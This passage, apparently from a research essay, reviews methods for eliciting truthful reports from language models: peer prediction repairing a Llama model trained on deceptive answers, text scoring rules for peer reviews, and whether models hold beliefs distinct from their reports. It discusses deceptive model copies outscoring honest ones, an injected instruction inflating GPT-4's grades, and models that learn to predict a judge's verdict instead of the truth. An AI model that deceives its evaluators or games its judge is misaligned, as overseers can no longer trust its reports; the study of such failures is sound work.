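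In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used a 135-million-parameter expert to rank answers to questions from a set of 37,079, and trained Llama to prefer the higher-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers, and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

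This result is promising, but it comes from repairing a deliberately damaged model. The same training had little effect on undamaged models. Larger experts also did worse at identifying correct answers, as the correlations below show.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
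| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the answer it reads, while a strong expert can work out the answer alone. This explains why the score might become less informative with a stronger expert, but not why the correlation becomes negative. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 across mathematics topics to 0.02 for humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

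The theorem covers a single model that deceives while the others are honest. With four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more of the copies were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when half the copies were deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. A developer therefore needs some other reason to think that most of the models are honest, or at least that they don't make the same errors.

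*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards models using a table of how often each pair of reports occurs together. Truthful reports maximise the expected reward, but so does a consistent relabelling of them.

Some training methods use the measure without its guarantee. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and treated the last answer as the group's. They measured how well each earlier answer predicted the last one, then trained every model on its own answer, with larger updates for less predictive answers. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. But this loss makes a model's own answer more likely even when it disagrees with the group's, so it doesn't reward models for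 predicting their peers, and the group's answer can also be wrong.

### Scoring written text

A trusted reviewer's written assessment can also take the place of an outcome. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) scores students' peer reviews of homework against an instructor's reviews. A language model lists the points that the instructor raises across several submissions, such as whether a proof's base case is correct. For each point, it records whether a review agrees, disagrees or doesn't mention it. A point's prior probability is the share of instructor reviews that agree with it.

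Suppose the instructor finds a base-case error in 20% of submissions. A V-shaped proper score with its kink at this 20% prior gives a student the following points.

| Student's review | Instructor finds an error | Instructor finds no error |
|---|---|---|
| Says there is an error | 1 | 0.375 |
| Says there is no error | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the homework scores 0.5 on average whatever she writes, while one who knows what the instructor will find scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7 on average.

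Wu and Hartline prove that honest reviews are optimal if the language model reads them perfectly and each student either knows the answer to a point or knows only the prior. An honest review here reports what the student believes about how the instructor would review the submission. If the instructor regularly misses an error, a student who notices it does better by leaving it out.

A student who hasn't read the submission provably can't get a higher expected score than by answering "I don't know", even if the language model misreads text or the student tries to manipulate it. Whatever she writes becomes a fixed report, and no fixed report has a higher expected score than the prior. Asking GPT-4 directly for a grade doesn't provide this protection. Adding an instruction to raise the grade increased scores by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

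They tested the method on three classes with 59 students in total. The table shows how closely the student ranking from each way of scoring the reviews agreed with overall course grades, where 1 is perfect agreement. The first column shows the most consistent of four versions of the text score.

| Class | Text score | GPT-4 asked directly | Instructor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
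| Algorithms 2 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Mechanism design | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With so few students, these differences are only suggestive. In both algorithms classes, asking GPT-4 directly gave scores that correlated better with the instructor's own (0.84 and 0.73) than the text score did (0.65 in each). The text score also depended heavily on the language model. With GPT-3.5, its correlation fell to 0.18 and 0.11.

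A proper score can still give more weight to the wrong points, such as neat presentation over a correct proof. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore fit the score to human ratings. For each point, they choose the six numbers in a table like the one for the base case. They choose these numbers to minimise the squared difference between the total score and the instructor's rating of the review, while keeping the score proper. Both the objective and the constraints are convex, so standard methods can find the best solution.

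On data from two algorithms classes, the fitted score had a mean squared error of 1.73, compared with 3.74 for giving every review the same score and 9.54 for the average V-shaped score. Its correlation with the instructor's ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.29 for the V-shaped score. Each assignment had only about 23 student reviews, so the score may partly be fitting noise. A proper score can also include points that depend only on the instructor's review. These points can improve the fit if students who review good homework tend to get higher ratings, but they give students no reason to write better reviews.

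### Inner beliefs and questions that nobody scores

The peer-prediction proofs assume that each participant already has a private answer, just as McCarthy's weatherman has a belief. A trained model may have no such belief, or it may have an internal estimate that guides its other behaviour but differs from its report. It is unclear whether a model's success on scored questions is evidence about its reports on unscored ones.

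Training on questions that can be scored may also improve a model's probabilities on questions that can't, because the model uses the same parameters for both. If the scored questions are varied enough, learning a general way to estimate what is true may be easier than learning a separate rule for each type of question. In the RLCR results, part of the improvement in calibration carried over to datasets that weren't used in training. This gives the view some support, although all of those questions had answers that someone could check.

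The argument against training on a judge's verdicts is that different models can have exactly the same training loss. Suppose one model outputs the probability that a claim is true, and another outputs the probability that the judge will accept it. If the judge makes no mistakes on the training questions, the two models give identical outputs there. On a false claim that the judge would accept, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Any proper scoring rule gives both models the same score on the training questions, however large the training set.

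Random checks can extend the incentive for honest reporting to questions that are rarely scored. If a developer checks 5% of reports against the truth, and the model can't tell which ones, the expected loss on every question is 5% of the ordinary loss, so honest reporting is still optimal. Shnayder and colleagues mention a similar proposal for human reviewers. But random checks work only if the developer could check every question. They give no incentive for honesty on a question such as what a historical figure privately thought, and a model that can recognise such questions could treat them differently.

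For rain forecasts, it is reasonable to say that a model's inner beliefs don't matter as long as its reports match the frequencies of outcomes, because a user can compare the reports with the weather. Users can't make that comparison when a question has no observable outcome, so they have to rely on whatever connects the report to the model's other knowledge.

Checking whether a model acts on its reports gives only limited evidence about that connection. The check would catch a model that reports 0.9 but chooses as if the probability were 0.5. But a model that predicts the judge's verdict could pass by using the same prediction in its reports and its choices. A more informative test uses claims that the developer knows are false but the judge would accept. If the model gives these claims low probabilities, it isn't just predicting the judge's verdict on them, though it might still do so on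 claims whose truth nobody knows.
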